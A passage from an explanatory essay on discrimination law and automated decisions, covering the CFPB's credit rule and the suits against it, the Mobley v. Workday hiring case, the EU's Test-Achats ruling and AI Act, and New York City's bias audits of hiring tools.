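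Critics argue that intent is especially hard to prove when decisions are automated. The CFPB responds that lenders remain liable for intentional proxies and that any remaining gap in protection is Congress's choice. The CFPB may be right about the statute, but its response does not address the practical objection. When a proxy emerges during training, no one chose it, so a court has no motives to examine.

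The concern about taking account of race deserves more weight, because a lender that chooses the less discriminatory of two models has to compare their results by race. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city of New Haven engaged in disparate treatment when it discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done much better. A lender that compares models before anyone applies has a stronger position than New Haven's because it takes nothing away from a known person, but courts have not settled the question.

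The rule does not change other laws. The Fair Housing Act still covers home loans, and Inclusive Communities allows disparate impact claims under it. Marta could still use that Act to challenge a mortgage lender's use of employment history, but for a car loan she would need a state law. New Jersey has its own disparate impact rule, which lenders have asked a federal court to strike down, arguing that it forces them towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

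Federal enforcement of disparate impact claims is shrinking across agencies. An executive order of April 2025 made it policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, and the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

Opponents have filed two lawsuits against the credit rule. Two non-profit groups and two consulting companies sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), their arguments include that the rule is arbitrary, that it exceeds the CFPB's authority, and that the agency's acting director was invalidly appointed. They may first have to establish standing, the legal right to sue. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the groups must show that the rule directly interfered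 with their core activities, and notes that a court dismissed a 2018 case by one of them, the National Fair Housing Alliance, for lack of standing.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit, in Massachusetts, on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) supports their case with the finding that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. This disparity is closer to a direct effect than a raw gap would be, but as with COMPAS, it is direct only relative to the recorded variables.

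A victory for the plaintiffs might not help people whom lenders reject in the meantime. The Act protects lenders who follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid.

### Mobley v. Workday

Most employers that screen applicants with software buy it from another company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software and got none. He sued Workday in a California federal court in 2023, and other applicants have since joined him.

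The court first had to decide whether a software vendor could be liable for its customers' hiring. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday does not count as an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it could be the employers' agent if they had delegated to Workday the rejecting and advancing of applicants. In the same 2024 ruling, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate impact claims continue. In 2025 she allowed applicants over 40 to pursue their age claims together.

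Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Judge Lin rejected this argument in early 2026, according to the trade publication HR Dive. She also dismissed some California claims and one applicant's disability claim, but let the applicants revise their complaint.

On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin ruled that Workday must face the revised complaint's claims under California's employment discrimination law. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she ruled this way because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates its screening tools at its California headquarters. She also revived the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma. HR Dive reports that the woman had now connected her rejections to screening based on medical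 leave and on patterns of treatment and recovery. The American Bazaar gives gaps in employment history as an example of these "proxy indicators". Judge Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because it was not added through the proper procedure.

In the latest decision, issued on 6 July according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on age. None of these decisions establishes that the software discriminates, because at this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim.

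Workday says the claims are false and its tools use only applicants' qualifications, not protected traits. An auditor could test part of that statement by changing names, graduation dates and other signals of race or age while keeping the rest of each application the same. If the scores never changed, the statement would be right about direct effects. Recent language models mostly show little or no penalty for Black names in such tests, but those results don't establish how Workday's system behaves.

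The disability claim needs a different test because an employment gap can look like a fact about qualifications. Suppose an applicant took nine months off for cancer treatment, and the interview cut-off is 73 points. An auditor submits three versions of her application.

| Version of the application | Score | Interview? |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-month gap, explained as medical leave | 71 | No |
| Nine-month gap, explained as travel | 71 | No |
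| No gap, with the same total experience | 76 | Yes |

The first two scores are equal, so the tool doesn't penalise illness more than travel, which fits the claim that it looks only at qualifications. But she loses the interview because of the gap, and she has the gap because she was ill. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" a person with a disability, unless they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. An applicant may therefore be able to rely on the effect on her own application without proving a statistical disparity between groups. The employer or vendor would then have to show that uninterrupted work matters for the job.

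The age claims depend more on group statistics, and causation could be hard to prove for them. Employers set up the software differently and make their own decisions after it has scored applicants. A gap in interview rates between older and younger applicants might come from the scoring, the employers' settings or the recruiters. To attribute the gap to Workday, the applicants would need to rerun real applications with the scoring switched off or changed, and only Workday and its customers have the systems and records needed to do so.

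### Accurate but unlawful prices in Europe

European equality law also distinguishes direct discrimination from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The best-known European ruling on statistical accuracy concerns insurance.

A 2004 EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let member states make an exception where accurate actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exception, and in 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. Without questioning the data, the Court reasoned that the directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes, so an exception with no time limit defeated the directive's aim.

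Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who independently advised the court before its ruling, had made a more causal argument. She observed that life expectancy depends heavily on work, diet, smoking and other habits. An insurer that prices by sex is using it as a convenient proxy for these causes of risk.

The European Commission's guidelines after the ruling still allowed insurers to use a factor correlated with sex if the factor itself affects risk. A car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men drive more powerful cars, but may not set prices by the driver's height or weight. Averaging over sex can quantify this distinction, because it keeps the effect of engine power on risk and removes the part of the prediction that comes from engine power's correlation with sex.

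The courts in Test-Achats and Manhart rejected accurate generalisations about sex, while the Wisconsin court in Loomis accepted one in a risk score. Whether a court accepts an accurate generalisation therefore depends on the statute and the kind of decision at least as much as on whether the court is European or American.

The European Union's AI Act will add duties for providers and users of high-risk systems, including software for hiring, scoring individuals' creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for such software. Providers will have to declare their systems' accuracy and examine training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act does not specify a disparity metric or require a causal audit.

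### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that lets employers use automated hiring tools only if the tools have had an independent audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law requires these ratios to be calculated but doesn't set a minimum that a tool must meet.

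The original score at the company with experience ratings contained a direct bonus for men. The median score was 0.40, and 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women scored above it, a ratio of 0.67. Averaging out sex changes these figures to 55 and 45 per cent and improves the ratio to 0.82. Nobody could tell from either ratio alone whether the score used sex.

A ratio calculated at the median score can also differ from the ratio for actual selections. The company hired everyone who scored at least 0.50, which was 40 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. The ratio of women's to men's hiring rates was therefore 0.50, rather than the 0.67 calculated at the median. The published figure may reflect an employer's decisions less well when the employer is more selective.

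The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. They do not cover age or disability, so a Workday customer could publish a complete audit without testing for either.
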